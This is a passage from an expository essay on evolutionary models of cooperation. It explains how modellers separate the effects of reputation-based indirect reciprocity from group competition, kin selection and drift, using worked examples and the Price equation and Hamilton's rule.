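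Leaving reproduction out strengthens the case that the norm sustains cooperation. If a deviant earns less in a model without births, no rule for reproduction can be responsible. In a model with births, cooperation might come from the norm, the rule for reproduction, or both.

The static model assumes infinitely large villages, which rules out drift, and its condition br_in > c is derived for deviants who arrive alone, without relatives. A simulation must use finite villages, where chance affects the outcome and a successful deviant soon has relatives as neighbours.

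### The same payoffs under three rules

Suppose a population consists of two groups of 100 people. Everyone in one group is a discriminator and earns 4, and everyone in the other is a defector and earns 0. Each person also has a baseline fitness of 1, which covers everything outside the game that affects reproduction. Each discriminator therefore has five children for every one that a defector has.

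If each group refills itself, 500 young discriminators compete for the 100 places in their own group, and the defectors' 100 children fill the other group. Discriminators remain half of the population however long this continues. If the modeller instead counts offspring across the whole population, 500 of the 600 children are discriminators, and their share rises to 5/6. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but the second adds group competition because the richer group can outgrow the poorer one.

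Reputation contributes nothing to this rise, because unconditional helpers also earn 4 among themselves and would rise to 5/6 too. To isolate the effect of reputation, the modeller has to mix the two groups before anyone plays. If donors know the recipient's record with probability q = 0.6, discriminators in the mixed population earn 1.8 and defectors earn 1. With the baseline added, the discriminators' share rises from 50 to 58 per cent. If unconditional helpers took the discriminators' place, they would earn 1.5 and defectors 2.5, so the helpers' share would fall.

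| Rule | Discriminators after one generation | Unconditional helpers after one generation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, each refilling itself | 50% | 50% |
| Separate groups, offspring counted across the population | 83% | 83% |
| Groups mixed before play, offspring counted across the population | 58% | 42% |

Only the mixed population distinguishes people who use reputations from people who help everyone.

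The choice of rule matters even more when discriminators are rare. Suppose they make up 10 per cent of the population, which is below the threshold of one sixth for q = 0.6. In a mixed population, their share falls to 9 per cent in the next generation. If they all live in one village out of ten and the modeller counts offspring across the population, their share rises to 36 per cent. Reputation could then sustain them in a mixed population, but group competition brought them past the threshold.

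### Whom people copy

Where behaviour spreads by imitation, the corresponding choice is whom people copy. *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter even without reputations. In its model, each player belongs to one or more groups and can pay 1 into each group's pool. The game multiplies each pool and divides it equally among the group's members. To update her behaviour, a player picks one of her groups and copies someone in it. Payoffs can influence her choice of group, her choice of person, or both.

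Wang and colleagues calculate how profitable the pool must be for contributors to outnumber defectors in the long run. They express this as the pool's multiplier divided by the average group size, which is roughly what a contributor gets back from each unit she pays. Averaged over five networks of political collaboration, the thresholds were:

| What payoffs influence | Return a contributor needs on each unit |
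|---|---|
| Choice of group only | 0.10 |
| Choice of group and of person | 0.85 |
| Choice of person only | 1.21 |

With a return of 1.21, contributors profit from their own contributions, so there is no longer a dilemma. When people choose a successful group and copy any of its members, contributing can spread even if a contributor gets back only a tenth of what she contributes. Defectors earn more than contributors within each group, but people are no more likely to copy them. The game is the same in every row, so the copying rule alone introduces competition between groups.

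Group competition can arise even if nobody looks at group averages. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022), people mostly copy members of their own group and occasionally copy outsiders. Members of cooperative groups earn more and so attract more imitators, and the dynamics resemble those of group selection models. The paper also finds that dividing a population into groups can make it less likely that a cooperative group forms.

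In Kessinger and colleagues' model of reputations, the equation for how strategies spread depends on how people choose whom to compare themselves with. Kessinger and colleagues first hold group membership fixed while strategies spread, and then let people move between groups. Separating the two steps shows which results depend on people joining the richer group.

Copying only neighbours can also help cooperation without any contest between groups. Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, simulated the eight norms on social networks with b = 2 and c = 1. In one version, people moved towards whichever strategy earned more on average in the whole population, and in the other, they copied their most successful neighbour. The local version sustained cooperation under a wider set of conditions. Podder and colleagues attribute this mainly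 to defection spreading more slowly, since only a defector's neighbours see how well he has done. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying only neighbours, though, because the versions also differ in whether people follow average earnings or the single best earner.

The same simulations revealed a weakness that a static test with a lone deviant cannot detect. Under four of the eight norms, including standing and judging, two people in bad standing who refuse to help each other both regain a good reputation. A lone defector never meets another defector, but numerous defectors often restore each other's reputations this way and can then exploit discriminators. In the simulations, these four norms began to fail when defectors made up 25 per cent of the starting population under global copying and 40 per cent under local copying. The failure comes from the reputation mechanism itself,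 and finding such failures is a good reason to add dynamics.

### How often people change strategy

A static analysis calculates reputations after many rounds, when they have settled. In a simulation, people may change strategy before their reputations settle. Podder and colleagues found that the faster people updated their strategies, the more often defectors took over.

Suppose q = 0.3 and newcomers start with a good reputation. A defector receives 5 the first time he is a recipient and 3.5 on average after that, while residents earn 4 per turn. If people compare payoffs after two turns, the defector has averaged 4.25 and seems to be doing better. After three turns he is level with the residents, and after four he is behind. A modeller who updates strategies every two turns would conclude that reputation cannot sustain cooperation, although reputation-based cooperation passes the static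 test.

### Where the copies live

Most modellers would let children stay near their parents, because it is simple and realistic. This is limited dispersal, which *Kin selection of time travel* lists as one of the three basic sources of kin selection. A reputation model with this rule therefore includes kinship even if the modeller didn't intend it.

In Taylor's models, competition between relatives can cancel this effect exactly. The same thing happens in the example where each group refills itself, because discriminators always meet discriminators but their children can displace only one another. But *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* shows that Taylor's result requires everyone to leave home with the same probability, however crowded it is. If the young are more likely to leave crowded places, staying near home favours helping, and if they are less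 likely to leave them, it works against helping. When the response to crowding can evolve, individuals come to leave crowded places more readily, and the extra competition caused by helping disappears. A modeller who added this response for realism would give unconditional help an advantage that has nothing to do with reputation.

A spatial model can produce group competition even if no groups are built into it. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* points out that nearly all models of group selection define the groups and their dynamics in advance. In its model, altruistic organisms form colonies on their own, and the colonies grow and split in two. Anyone who places reputation-based helpers on a grid, with offspring born next to their parents, therefore has to check whether clusters of helpers are multiplying in the same way.

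### Luck in small groups

Genetic drift can keep a strategy common even if selection disfavours it. Suppose a population is half discriminators and half defectors, and defectors have a 4 per cent fitness advantage. Selection then reduces the discriminators' share by about one percentage point in a generation. Drift typically moves the share up or down by about five points in a group of 100, but by only half a point in a population of 10,000. Over many generations, the effects of selection accumulate and those of drift partly cancel out, but in a small group a strategy may become common or disappear before selection has had much effect.

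Early evidence for scoring came from simulations that Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1998. Scoring appeared to sustain cooperation in them, although it penalises discriminators for refusing to help defectors. In 2001 Leimar and Hammerstein studied scoring in an island model, in which a population consists of many groups that exchange some migrants. They varied the gene flow between groups to see how much cooperation under scoring depended on a group's isolation.

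| Population | Rounds in which donors helped |
|---|---|
| One isolated group | 39% |
| One isolated group, with errors | about 30% |
| Many groups, limited gene flow | 9% |
| Many groups, more gene flow | 2% |

When migration links the groups into one larger population, selection has more influence relative to drift, and cooperation almost disappears even though the norm is unchanged. Much of scoring's earlier success therefore depended on drift. According to Podder and colleagues, Leimar and Hammerstein found that scoring needs either very strong drift or a very low cost of helping.

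Leimar and Hammerstein's version of the island model does not isolate the effect of reputation, because more productive groups also send out more migrants. Gene flow therefore helps helpful groups spread as well as weakening drift. Helping declined anyway, so that advantage was too small to sustain scoring, and the result counts more strongly against the norm. If helping had increased with gene flow, the simulations could not have shown whether reputation or the migrants from richer groups were responsible.

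*Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* describes similar differences between earlier models with private opinions. Under versions of the judging norm, defectors usually displaced discriminators, but discriminators and unconditional helpers were common in an island model where offspring stayed on their own island.

### When contests come faster than defectors

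Masuda also considers adding reproduction and competition between villages to his model. People with higher payoffs would have more children, who would stay in the village, and richer villages would sometimes replace poorer ones. Cooperation can then survive even if br_in is less than c.

Suppose that everyone helps everyone, b = 5, c = 1 and r_in = 0.1, so br_in is 0.5, less than c. A lone defector earns 4.5 while the resident discriminators earn 4, and his descendants spread through the village. As they multiply, they refuse to help more outsiders, the village's reputation worsens, and outsiders help it less. When half the villagers are defectors, a defector earns about 2.3 and a discriminator about 1.5, so defection is still spreading. But the village earns 1.9 on average, while other villages earn 4. If contests are frequent, a richer village soon replaces it.

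Cooperation therefore lasts if contests between villages happen much more often than new defectors appear. The argument does not depend on how quickly defectors spread within a village, since even a partly invaded village is poorer than its neighbours. Masuda can rely on this because, in all but three of the 270 stable pairs with perfect cooperation inside groups, the residents earn at least as much as any deviant group of the kind he considers, as long as b exceeds c.

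As a rough illustration of "much more frequent", suppose a defector appears in each village and takes it over once in 1,000 years on average, while each village faces a contest once in 10 years and the richer side always wins. A defecting village then lasts about 10 years, so about 1 per cent of villages are defecting at any time. If defectors appeared once in 10 years and contests came once in 1,000, every village would end up defecting.

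The argument assumes that children never leave their village. If people migrate, defecting villages can send defectors to other villages, adding to those who arise by mutation. In the same example, if each defecting village turned another to defection about once in 20 years, the share of defecting villages would double to 2 per cent. If it did so more than once in 10 years, defection would spread faster than contests could remove it.

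*Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds a related effect among people who meet the same partners repeatedly. In its model, people imitate members of their own group much more often than they imitate outsiders or try new strategies. Evolution then depends largely on how often people copy outsiders compared with how often new strategies arise.

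Cooney and colleagues give an exact formula for how reputation and group competition combine. In a single group, their condition for cooperation is again bq > c. With competition between groups, cooperation can survive if

b/c > 1 + (1 − q)θ / (λ + θq),

where λ is the relative strength of competition between groups and θ, as before, is larger when highly cooperative groups are scarce at the start. With b/c = 5 and θ = 1, raising q from 0 to 0.1 halves the λ required, from 0.25 to 0.125. At q = 0.2 the requirement falls to zero, because reputation is then just enough by itself. Unlike in Masuda's argument, the speed of selection within groups does matter here, since λ measures one kind of competition against the other. This is because Cooney and colleagues start with groups that already contain defectors, while his villages are free of them until a mutant appears.

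When br_in is greater than c, cooperation in Masuda's model does not need contests between villages. A lone defector earns less than the residents, so defection never spreads and there are no invaded villages to replace. Even if such villages fought often, that would not be evidence that war sustains their cooperation. Contests may still affect which norm the villages follow. Models of evolving norms often include contests, as *Stern-Judging* does, or let groups with different norms grow and shrink, as *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) does.

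### Adding dynamics without adding a mechanism

To isolate the effect of reputation, a modeller can choose a reproduction rule that excludes group competition and kin selection. The simplest is to count offspring across the whole population and assign each newborn to a random village before anyone plays. Villages then have nearly the same mix of strategies, so no village stays richer than the others for long, and neighbours are no more alike than people from different villages.

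If a model needs villages that last, for instance to study migration, each village should be large, refill itself from its own members, and send out the same number of migrants whatever it earns. Whether or not villages last, other settings can bring back group competition or kin selection, so the modeller should check each one.

| Choice | Setting that leaves only reputation | What other settings can add |
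|---|---|---|
| Population size | Large enough that a tenfold increase changes nothing | Drift |
| Home of newborns | A random village, assigned before play | Relatedness, if children stay near their parents or join their own type |
| Model for imitation | Anyone in the population, judged by that person's own payoff, with strategies evenly mixed across villages | Group competition, if people look for successful groups or if villages differ; slower spread of defection, if people copy only neighbours |
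| Village size | Fixed and equal | Group competition, if richer villages grow, split or replace others |
| Migration | The same number from every village | Group competition, if richer villages send more; an advantage for kin, if crowding affects who leaves |
| Time between changes of strategy | Long enough for reputations to settle | A temporary advantage for defectors who still have a good name |
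| New strategies | Single arrivals of every type, including unconditional helpers | Assortment, if a whole group of one type arrives together |

The modeller can then test the model by replacing the discriminators with unconditional helpers and mixing them with defectors. Reputation cannot protect these helpers, so their share should fall to zero. If they persist, something in the rules for reproduction favours helping, and the modeller has to find it before crediting reputation with any cooperation among discriminators.

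## Models in which reputation and group competition act together

Some models deliberately combine reputation and group competition. To separate their effects, an investigator has to find out whether competition sustains cooperation within groups or only determines which group's norm spreads.

### Choosing among stable norms

In 1990 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed competition among groups whose arrangements are already stable, which Smith calls equilibrium selection. Suppose that a tenth of all villages follow the judging norm and earn 3.92 a round, as in the earlier table with 2 per cent errors, while in the rest everyone defects and earns 0. A lone deviant loses in either kind of village, so both arrangements are stable. Each village has a contest with a random other village once a century on average, and the poorer one adopts the richer one's ways. After about 440 years, nine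 tenths of the villages follow the judging norm. If contests come once in a thousand years, the same change takes ten times as long.

Unconditional helpers could not spread through such rare contests, because defectors would take over their villages between contests. With discriminators, selection inside each village preserves the differences between villages. When q = 0.6, discriminators have higher payoffs than defectors wherever they make up more than a sixth of a village. If defectors replaced 80 of the discriminators in a village of 100, the remaining discriminators would therefore still recover, while ten discriminators who joined a defector village of the same size would not spread.

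If the contests stop after 220 years, half of the villages keep cooperating and half keep defecting. Reputation therefore explains why people in a cooperative village keep helping, and competition explains how many villages are cooperative. Investigators who measure only whether cooperation declines after the contests stop will miss the effect of competition, so they also need to record the share of villages that follow each norm.

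### Tribes in conflict

In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub simulated 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe follows one norm, a list of eight verdicts, one for each combination of the donor's act, the donor's standing and the recipient's standing. Each member meets every other member once per generation. A witness judges the donor by the tribe's norm, and the whole tribe accepts the verdict. People then copy strategies within the tribe, mostly from those who earned more, and random changes give two or three of the 64 a new strategy.

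Pairs of tribes come into conflict with a probability of 1 per cent. In the simplest version, the tribe with the higher average payoff wins. In another, each tribe holds out for a random time that is longer on average for a richer tribe, so a tribe that earns 4 beats one that earns 1 in 80 per cent of their conflicts. A further version uses a game of threat and retreat from *The evolution of norms* (2006), by the same three authors. After a conflict, the loser's norm shifts towards the winner's, one verdict at a time. Each member of the losing tribe also has a 0.5 per cent chance of being replaced by someone from the winning tribe.

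Each simulation began with random norms and strategies and ran for 10,000 generations, with 500 runs for each value of the benefit. The judging norm emerged under every form of conflict, and the form affected only how quickly it emerged.

Strategies inside a tribe spread by individual success, so reputation explains why a tribe that follows the judging norm cooperates. The paper also tests several norms one at a time, with all 16 strategies competing. Judging did best over a wide range of benefits, and scoring did much worse than the other norms.

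Conflict explains why the tribes came to share the judging norm, since the model doesn't let individuals adopt a different norm from their tribe's. Among 64 random norms, only about two would belong to the leading eight. If an investigator prevented all conflict from the beginning, most tribes would probably never cooperate, and conflict would seem to sustain cooperation. If the investigator stopped conflict at the end instead, the tribes would keep their norms and go on helping.

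The division is imperfect because conflict also moves people between tribes. On average, one person changes tribe in every three conflicts, and the paper reports that without this movement a tribe can get stuck with uncooperative strategies. Victory may therefore help cooperation start inside a tribe as well as spread the norm. A modeller could separate the two effects by moving the same number of people between randomly chosen tribes, regardless of which tribes had won.

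A tribe of discriminators earns the same under judging and standing, so average payoffs alone do not explain why judging beat standing. But these tribes always contain some people with new strategies, and judging lowers the payoffs of unconditional helpers more than standing does. Under standing, unconditional helpers can therefore build up more easily, which makes it easier for defectors to spread. The paper itself stresses that judging is unambiguous, since the donor has one good move and one bad one in every encounter.

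### A norm that lasts but cannot spread

*Stern-Judging* assigns norms to tribes, whereas *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) assigns them to individuals. Each player has an action rule and an assessment rule, forms private opinions and makes mistakes independently of the others. The 16 action rules and 256 assessment rules make 4,096 combinations, or 2,080 strategies when those that differ only by swapping the words "good" and "bad" count as one. Murase and Hilbe ran more than 500 million simulations on a supercomputer to work out how often each strategy would take over a group of 50 players using any other.

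In a single well-mixed population, people helped less than 20 per cent of the time. With only the 36 strategies that do not depend on the donor's own standing, there was almost no cooperation.

The standing norm is one of those 36 strategies, and under suitable conditions it is stable once common. It fails because it cannot spread among defectors, who regain good standing by refusing to help one another, as in Podder and colleagues' simulations. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone shares the same opinions and nobody makes mistakes. If discriminators make up a tenth of the population, 47 per cent of the defectors are in good standing at any time. The discriminators waste help on them and earn −0.03, while the defectors earn 0.24.

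With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators do better only if they make up more than c/b, or 20 per cent, of the population. In a group of 50, a newcomer's strategy would therefore have to spread to about ten people by chance. Kessinger and colleagues derive the same threshold for shared opinions, and error rates of 2 per cent in both acting and judging raise it to 21 per cent. The earlier formula for discriminators among defectors gave a threshold of zero when donors could see every record, but it assumed that defectors always stay in bad standing.

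A norm that Murase and Hilbe call L1, one of the leading eight, removes this obstacle. Under L1, helping always earns a good reputation, and refusing earns a bad one unless a donor in good standing refuses someone in bad standing. Defectors therefore cannot restore their reputations by refusing one another. When discriminators make up 10 per cent of the same simplified population, they earn 0.4 and defectors earn 0.

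L1 can displace defectors, but it does not last in a single population. When almost everyone is in good standing, other lenient strategies such as standing earn nearly the same and can replace L1 by drift. Unconditional helpers can then replace those strategies, and defectors easily take over from the helpers. L1 did well in simulations with only L1, unconditional helpers and defectors, but the full set of strategies opened indirect routes to its collapse.

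### Copying successful outsiders

Murase and Hilbe then divided the population into many groups of 50. People play only within their group and usually copy other members. Occasionally they adopt a random new strategy or copy someone from another group. The more an outsider earns compared with them, the more likely they are to copy that person. Cooperation became almost complete over a wide range of benefits and error rates, and L1 and a close variant were usually the most common strategies.

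Murase and Hilbe stress that selection in their model always acts on individuals, because no group replaces another. But their model uses the copying rule from the earlier model of direct reciprocity, in which cooperative groups attract more imitators. Members of a group usually all use the same strategy, so copying a richer outsider amounts to copying a richer group, which is group competition by the definition used earlier.

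This is a limited kind of group competition, however, because the copied strategy arrives with one person and still has to succeed among his neighbours. For example, a defector who earns 0 and compares himself with someone who earns 4 in a group of unconditional helpers has a 98 per cent chance of switching under the model's copying rule. But he then earns about 1 less than everyone else in his own group, and the chance that unconditional help spreads to the other 49 members is far below one in a billion billion. A helper who compares himself with a defector from a poor group copies him only 1.8 per cent of the time, but when he does, defection takes over the helper's group two times in three.

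| Strategies available | One group of 50 | Many groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional helpers and defectors only | Almost no cooperation | Almost no cooperation |
| The 36 that ignore the donor's standing | Almost no cooperation | Usually below 50% |
| All 2,080 | Below 20% | Almost complete over a wide range |

The first row follows from the calculation above, and the other rows are Murase and Hilbe's results. Copying between groups does not sustain help without reputation, and reputation sustains little help in a single group.

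The last column does not isolate group competition, because having many groups also limits the damage from drift. When a single population shifts from L1 to unconditional help and then to defection, no cooperators are left to copy, but when this happens in one group among many, the others still follow L1. Murase and Hilbe find that a few groups of defectors also persist, and these stop unconditional helpers from taking over everywhere. Cooperation therefore depends on having enough groups, and in simulations with a finite number of groups, it appeared only as that number rose.

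The earlier control, in which people copy outsiders at random, would show how much copying *successful* outsiders contributes. L1 might still spread between groups under this control, because it can spread among defectors inside a group. If cooperation remained almost complete, it would be explained by reputation and the division into many groups, without competition between them.

### Moving to a better-paid group

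In Kessinger and colleagues' model, people can join groups with higher payoffs, and anyone who moves adopts the new group's norm. People also play with members of other groups, unlike in Murase and Hilbe's model.

Under these rules a norm can win without making its followers more cooperative. If half the population follows judging and half follows standing, with 2 per cent errors, people in each half think well of 96 per cent of their own group. The standing group thinks well of 83 per cent of the judging group, but the judging group thinks well of only 75 per cent of the standing group. The judging group therefore gets more help from the other group than it gives. If help has a benefit b = 5 and a cost c = 1, the judging group earns about (b + c) × 0.08 / 2 = 0.24 more per round.

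The judging group gains because it receives more help from outsiders than it gives them. If either norm took over the whole population, people would help one another about equally often. Competition between groups therefore explains why judging spreads, but the extra 0.24 does not measure how much the norm benefits a population that follows it.

Competition between groups can favour a norm that endangers cooperation. With b = 2, a group that follows shunning can outcompete one that follows judging, because its members waste less help on outsiders. Kessinger and colleagues point out that as the shunning group grows, defectors could invade the population. Their model of competing norms contains only discriminators, so it cannot show such an invasion.

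The three models also differ in which norm wins.

| Model | How a person's norm can change | How richer groups gain | Opinions | Usual winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stern-Judging* | The tribe loses a conflict | Their norm spreads to the tribes they defeat | Shared within the tribe | Judging |
| Murase and Hilbe | By copying someone or trying a new strategy | Outsiders copy their members | Private | L1 |
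| Kessinger and colleagues | By joining another group | Outsiders join them | Shared within the group | Judging |

Group competition may cause some cooperative norm to spread, but which norm spreads seems to depend less on how groups compete than on how well people's opinions agree. Judging won under every kind of conflict in *Stern-Judging*, and it also won when people moved between groups by choice. But when Kessinger and colleagues let people who followed different norms form private opinions, judging did poorly, and standing beat the other three norms over a range of benefits. Murase and Hilbe also found judging ineffective when opinions are private.

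### When help changes the resources

*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* extends Kessinger and colleagues' model by adding a shared resource, such as a fishery, whose level n ranges from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (abundant). Helping costs the donor nc and refusing costs (1 − n)c, so the net cost of helping is (2n − 1)c. This is zero at n = 0.5, and below that the donor does better by helping than by refusing. The resource recovers when people cooperate often enough and otherwise shrinks.

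This gives discriminators another way to start spreading. With b = 5, c = 1 and 2 per cent errors, they need to make up 21 per cent of the population when the resource is abundant, but only 11 per cent at n = 0.75. Widespread defection depletes the resource until discriminators can spread from small numbers, and the resource recovers once they spread. In simulations with b = 3 and a single group that followed the judging norm, discriminators took over the whole population from any starting point. There were no other groups, so group competition played no part in this result.

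When two groups with different norms compete, judging is still the strongest of the four norms, and the feedback increases its advantage. With b = 2, judging displaces scoring and shunning whatever the groups' initial sizes. Against standing, the outcome still depends on the initial sizes, but judging wins from a larger share of them.

The state of the resource also affects what competition rewards. With b = 5 and c = 1, a difference in how much help people give within their own groups has a weight of 4 when the resource is abundant and 6 when it is exhausted. A difference in how much help the groups give each other has a weight of 6 when the resource is abundant and 4 when it is exhausted. Competition therefore puts more weight on giving outsiders less help than one receives when the resource is abundant, and more weight on cooperating within the group when it is exhausted.

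An investigator who finds cooperation in such a model should first check the value of n. When n is below 0.5, helping gives the donor a direct net benefit, so cooperation is not evidence for reputation or group competition. Fixing n at 1 restores the ordinary donation game and lets the investigator see what the two mechanisms can do without the feedback.

### Changing one mechanism at a time

The simplest way to compare the two mechanisms is to vary the strength of each while holding the other constant. *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (Cooney 2024) describes a population with a very large number of very large groups of discriminators and defectors. Discriminators recognise defectors with probability q and refuse to help those they recognise. Groups meet in pairs, and the one with the higher average payoff is more likely to win and replace the other with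 a copy of itself. For example, if the largest possible difference in average payoff is 4, a group averaging 3 beats a group averaging 1 in 75 per cent of contests. The parameter λ is the strength of this competition relative to selection within groups.

When q is below c/b, which is 0.2 here, defectors earn more than discriminators in every group, and only competition can maintain cooperation. It succeeds if

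λ > θ(c − bq),

where θ, as before, is larger when highly cooperative groups are scarce at the start. The average payoff then settles at

(b − c) × [1 − θ(c − bq)/λ].

These values of λ are four times those in Cooney and colleagues' formula, because the chance of winning here depends on the payoff difference as a share of the largest possible one. With b = 5, c = 1 and θ = 1, the long-run average payoffs are as follows:

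| Chance of recognising a defector | No competition | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| q = 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| q = 0.15 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| q = 0.30 | 4 or 0 in each group | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The table shows why we can't always divide the credit between the two mechanisms into percentages. At q = 0.15 and λ = 1, the population earns 3, but it earns nothing if either mechanism is missing. At q = 0.10 and λ = 2, it also earns 3. Removing competition lowers that by 3 and hiding records lowers it by 1, so the losses add up to 4, more than the population earned. An investigator should report both losses instead of turning them into shares.

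Above q = 0.2 the role of competition changes. At q = 0.30, a group that starts with more than 58 per cent discriminators reaches full cooperation without competition between groups, and a group that starts with fewer ends in defection. Cooney (2019), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, found that any amount of competition brings the whole population to full cooperation if some groups start above the threshold, though weak competition takes longer. Boyd and Richerson described this process.

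Competition may also be able to support cooperation that doesn't need it. At q = 0.30 and λ = 2, stopping the contests after cooperation has spread does no harm. Yet a population that starts again with its records hidden still earns 2, because competition this strong can sustain some help without reputation. So if some cooperation survives without records, that doesn't show that competition was sustaining it while the records were visible.

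Group competition does not make it easier to tell reputation from assortment. In Cooney and colleagues' formulas, cooperation requires the same benefit whether people meet their own type with an extra probability r or recognise defectors with probability q, if r equals q. Average payoffs are also the same when r and q are below c/b. The two mechanisms differ only when r and q are above c/b and groups do not compete. Helpers can then spread from small numbers under assortment, but discriminators cannot. An investigator can therefore tell the two apart by starting isolated groups with different shares of cooperators.

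Cooney's model leaves out unconditional helpers, so q > c/b shows only that a group can resist defectors. Murase and Hilbe's players observed every act, yet their single population cooperated less than 20 per cent of the time, partly because unconditional helpers displaced the discriminators and let defectors in. Above c/b, group competition may therefore restore cooperation as well as choose among norms. When a cooperative village occasionally collapses, richer neighbours can replace it or its people can copy them. Stopping the contests would then not reduce cooperation immediately, but cooperation would disappear from one village after another as collapses went unrepaired. A simulation can detect this only if it includes unconditional helpers and runs for much longer than a village typically takes to collapse.

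## What the Price equation and Hamilton's rule can and cannot decide

In the tests described so far, researchers change something in a population and observe whether cooperation survives. Biologists also use formulas that divide an evolutionary change into parts, such as selection within groups and selection between them. These formulas require only a record of each person's type, group and number of offspring, with no intervention. But two formulas can divide the same change differently, and neither of the two most common ones has a term for reputation.

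### Dividing a change between groups and individuals

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published his equation in 1970. It describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a parent's trait value, and w is the parent's number of offspring divided by the population average. The first term, Cov(w, z), represents selection and measures how much parents with higher trait values tend to have more offspring. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by the number of offspring. It is zero if children always behave like their parents.

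In a population of groups, selection splits into two parts:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + average of Cov(w, z) inside each group

W and Z are the group's averages of w and z. Cov(W, Z) measures the extent to which groups with more of the trait also have more offspring.

The two villages of 100 people, with 80 and 20 per cent helpers, show how the split works. When each person's number of children equalled their payoff, the helpers' overall share rose from 50 to 60 per cent. The first village had 1.6 times the average number of children and the second 0.4 times. If the shares inside the villages had stayed the same, this difference would have raised the helpers' overall share by 18 points. But the helpers' share fell by 5 points in the first village and 20 in the second. Weighted by the number of children, those falls average 8 points, leaving an overall rise of 10 points.

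Contextual analysis divides the same change in another way. It fits an equation for each person's offspring:

w = α + β₁z + β₂Z

β₁ is the effect of a person's own type and β₂ is the effect of the group's average, with the other held constant. The part of the change that comes from people's own types is β₁ times the variance of z, and the part that comes from their groups is β₂ times the variance of Z. The table applies both methods to three cases, all starting with the same two villages. In the third, discriminators replace the helpers, q is 0.6, and everyone meets people from both villages equally often.

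| Case | Change in share (points) | Price: between villages | Price: within villages | Contextual: village | Contextual: own type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers help only their own village, no limit on children | +10.0 | +18.0 | −8.0 | +22.5 | −12.5 |
| The same, but each village refills itself to 100 | −12.5 | 0 | −12.5 | +7.0 | −19.5 |
| Discriminators and defectors meet across both villages | +14.3 | +5.1 | +9.1 | 0 | +14.3 |

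In the third case, a person's payoff doesn't depend on which village they live in. A discriminator earns 1.8 and a defector 1.0 in both villages. Price's split still assigns 5.1 points to selection between villages, only because the first village contains more discriminators. Contextual analysis correctly finds no effect of the village.

Contextual analysis has the opposite weakness in the second case. It assigns 7 points to the village even though the villages cannot outgrow each other, because a helper leaves more surviving children among helpers than among defectors. *Price's equation made clear* similarly argues that contextual analysis does not capture group selection in the traditional sense, because it treats selection as acting on the individual's offspring rather than the group's.

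*Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviews 94 studies of group selection and concludes that the terms of such a split do not by themselves identify causes. Whether the term for differences between groups represents a process between groups depends on how the differences arose. Nor do the terms by themselves identify reputation as a cause. Every figure in the third row would be the same if the discriminators were simply better farmers who earned 0.8 more than everyone else.

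### Reputation in Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule, br > c, comes closer than the Price equation to telling reputation-based cooperation apart from group competition and kin selection, because it concerns who receives the help. In its usual form, r measures how alike partners are in type. In 1985, David Queller proposed a more general form that replaces the partner's type with the partner's behaviour. This form is satisfied when people who carry the helping type receive enough extra help to make up for the extra help they give.

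In one example, a well-mixed group is half discriminators and half defectors, with b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.6. Discriminators keep a good reputation when they refuse to help defectors. They always help each other, so a discriminator receives help 0.5 of the time. She gives help 0.7 of the time, 0.5 to other discriminators and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to defectors whose records she can't see. Defectors receive help 0.2 of the time and give none. The payoffs are therefore 5 × 0.5 − 0.7 = 1.8 for discriminators and 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 for defectors.

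Queller's rule compares the differences between the two types:

b × (extra help received) > c × (extra help given)

Discriminators receive 0.3 more help than defectors and give 0.7 more, so Hamilton's rule holds, because 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 exceeds 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. The ratio 0.3/0.7, about 0.43, takes the place of r. Relatedness itself is zero, because a discriminator is no more likely than a defector to meet a discriminator. Reputation therefore produces assortment by directing more help to discriminators, not by changing whom they meet.

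Unlike relatedness, this coefficient depends on how common discriminators are.

| Share of discriminators | Extra help they receive | Extra help they give | Coefficient | b × coefficient | Their advantage in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.65 | −0.16 |
| 1/6 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 2.14 | +0.80 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 2.87 | +1.76 |
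| Almost 100% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.00 | +2.00 |

When almost everyone is a discriminator, the coefficient equals q and Queller's rule becomes bq > c. This is why the rule for indirect reciprocity has the same form as the rule for kin selection. When discriminators are rare, the coefficient falls toward zero, which explains the threshold of one sixth found earlier.

Suzuki and Toquenaga (2005), in *Effects of information and group structure on evolution of altruism*, applied both decompositions to a reputation model in which each person has one of two scores. Their covariance analysis showed that the bias in who receives help is proportional to the chance of having correct information. The same is true in the worked example, where the extra help that discriminators receive is q times their share of the population. They also found that the condition for altruism to spread depended on the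 number of rounds people played.

Suzuki and Toquenaga then divided the population into groups and used contextual analysis. Group selection was most effective when people had little chance of knowing a partner's score, little chance of meeting again, or both. This agrees with Cooney's formula for competing groups, in which competition has to be stronger when q is low. But in contextual analysis, "group selection" means that a group's composition affects its members' success. This can happen even if no group outgrows another (second row of the first table), so the result does not establish that stopping contests between groups would end cooperation.

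### Acts and types

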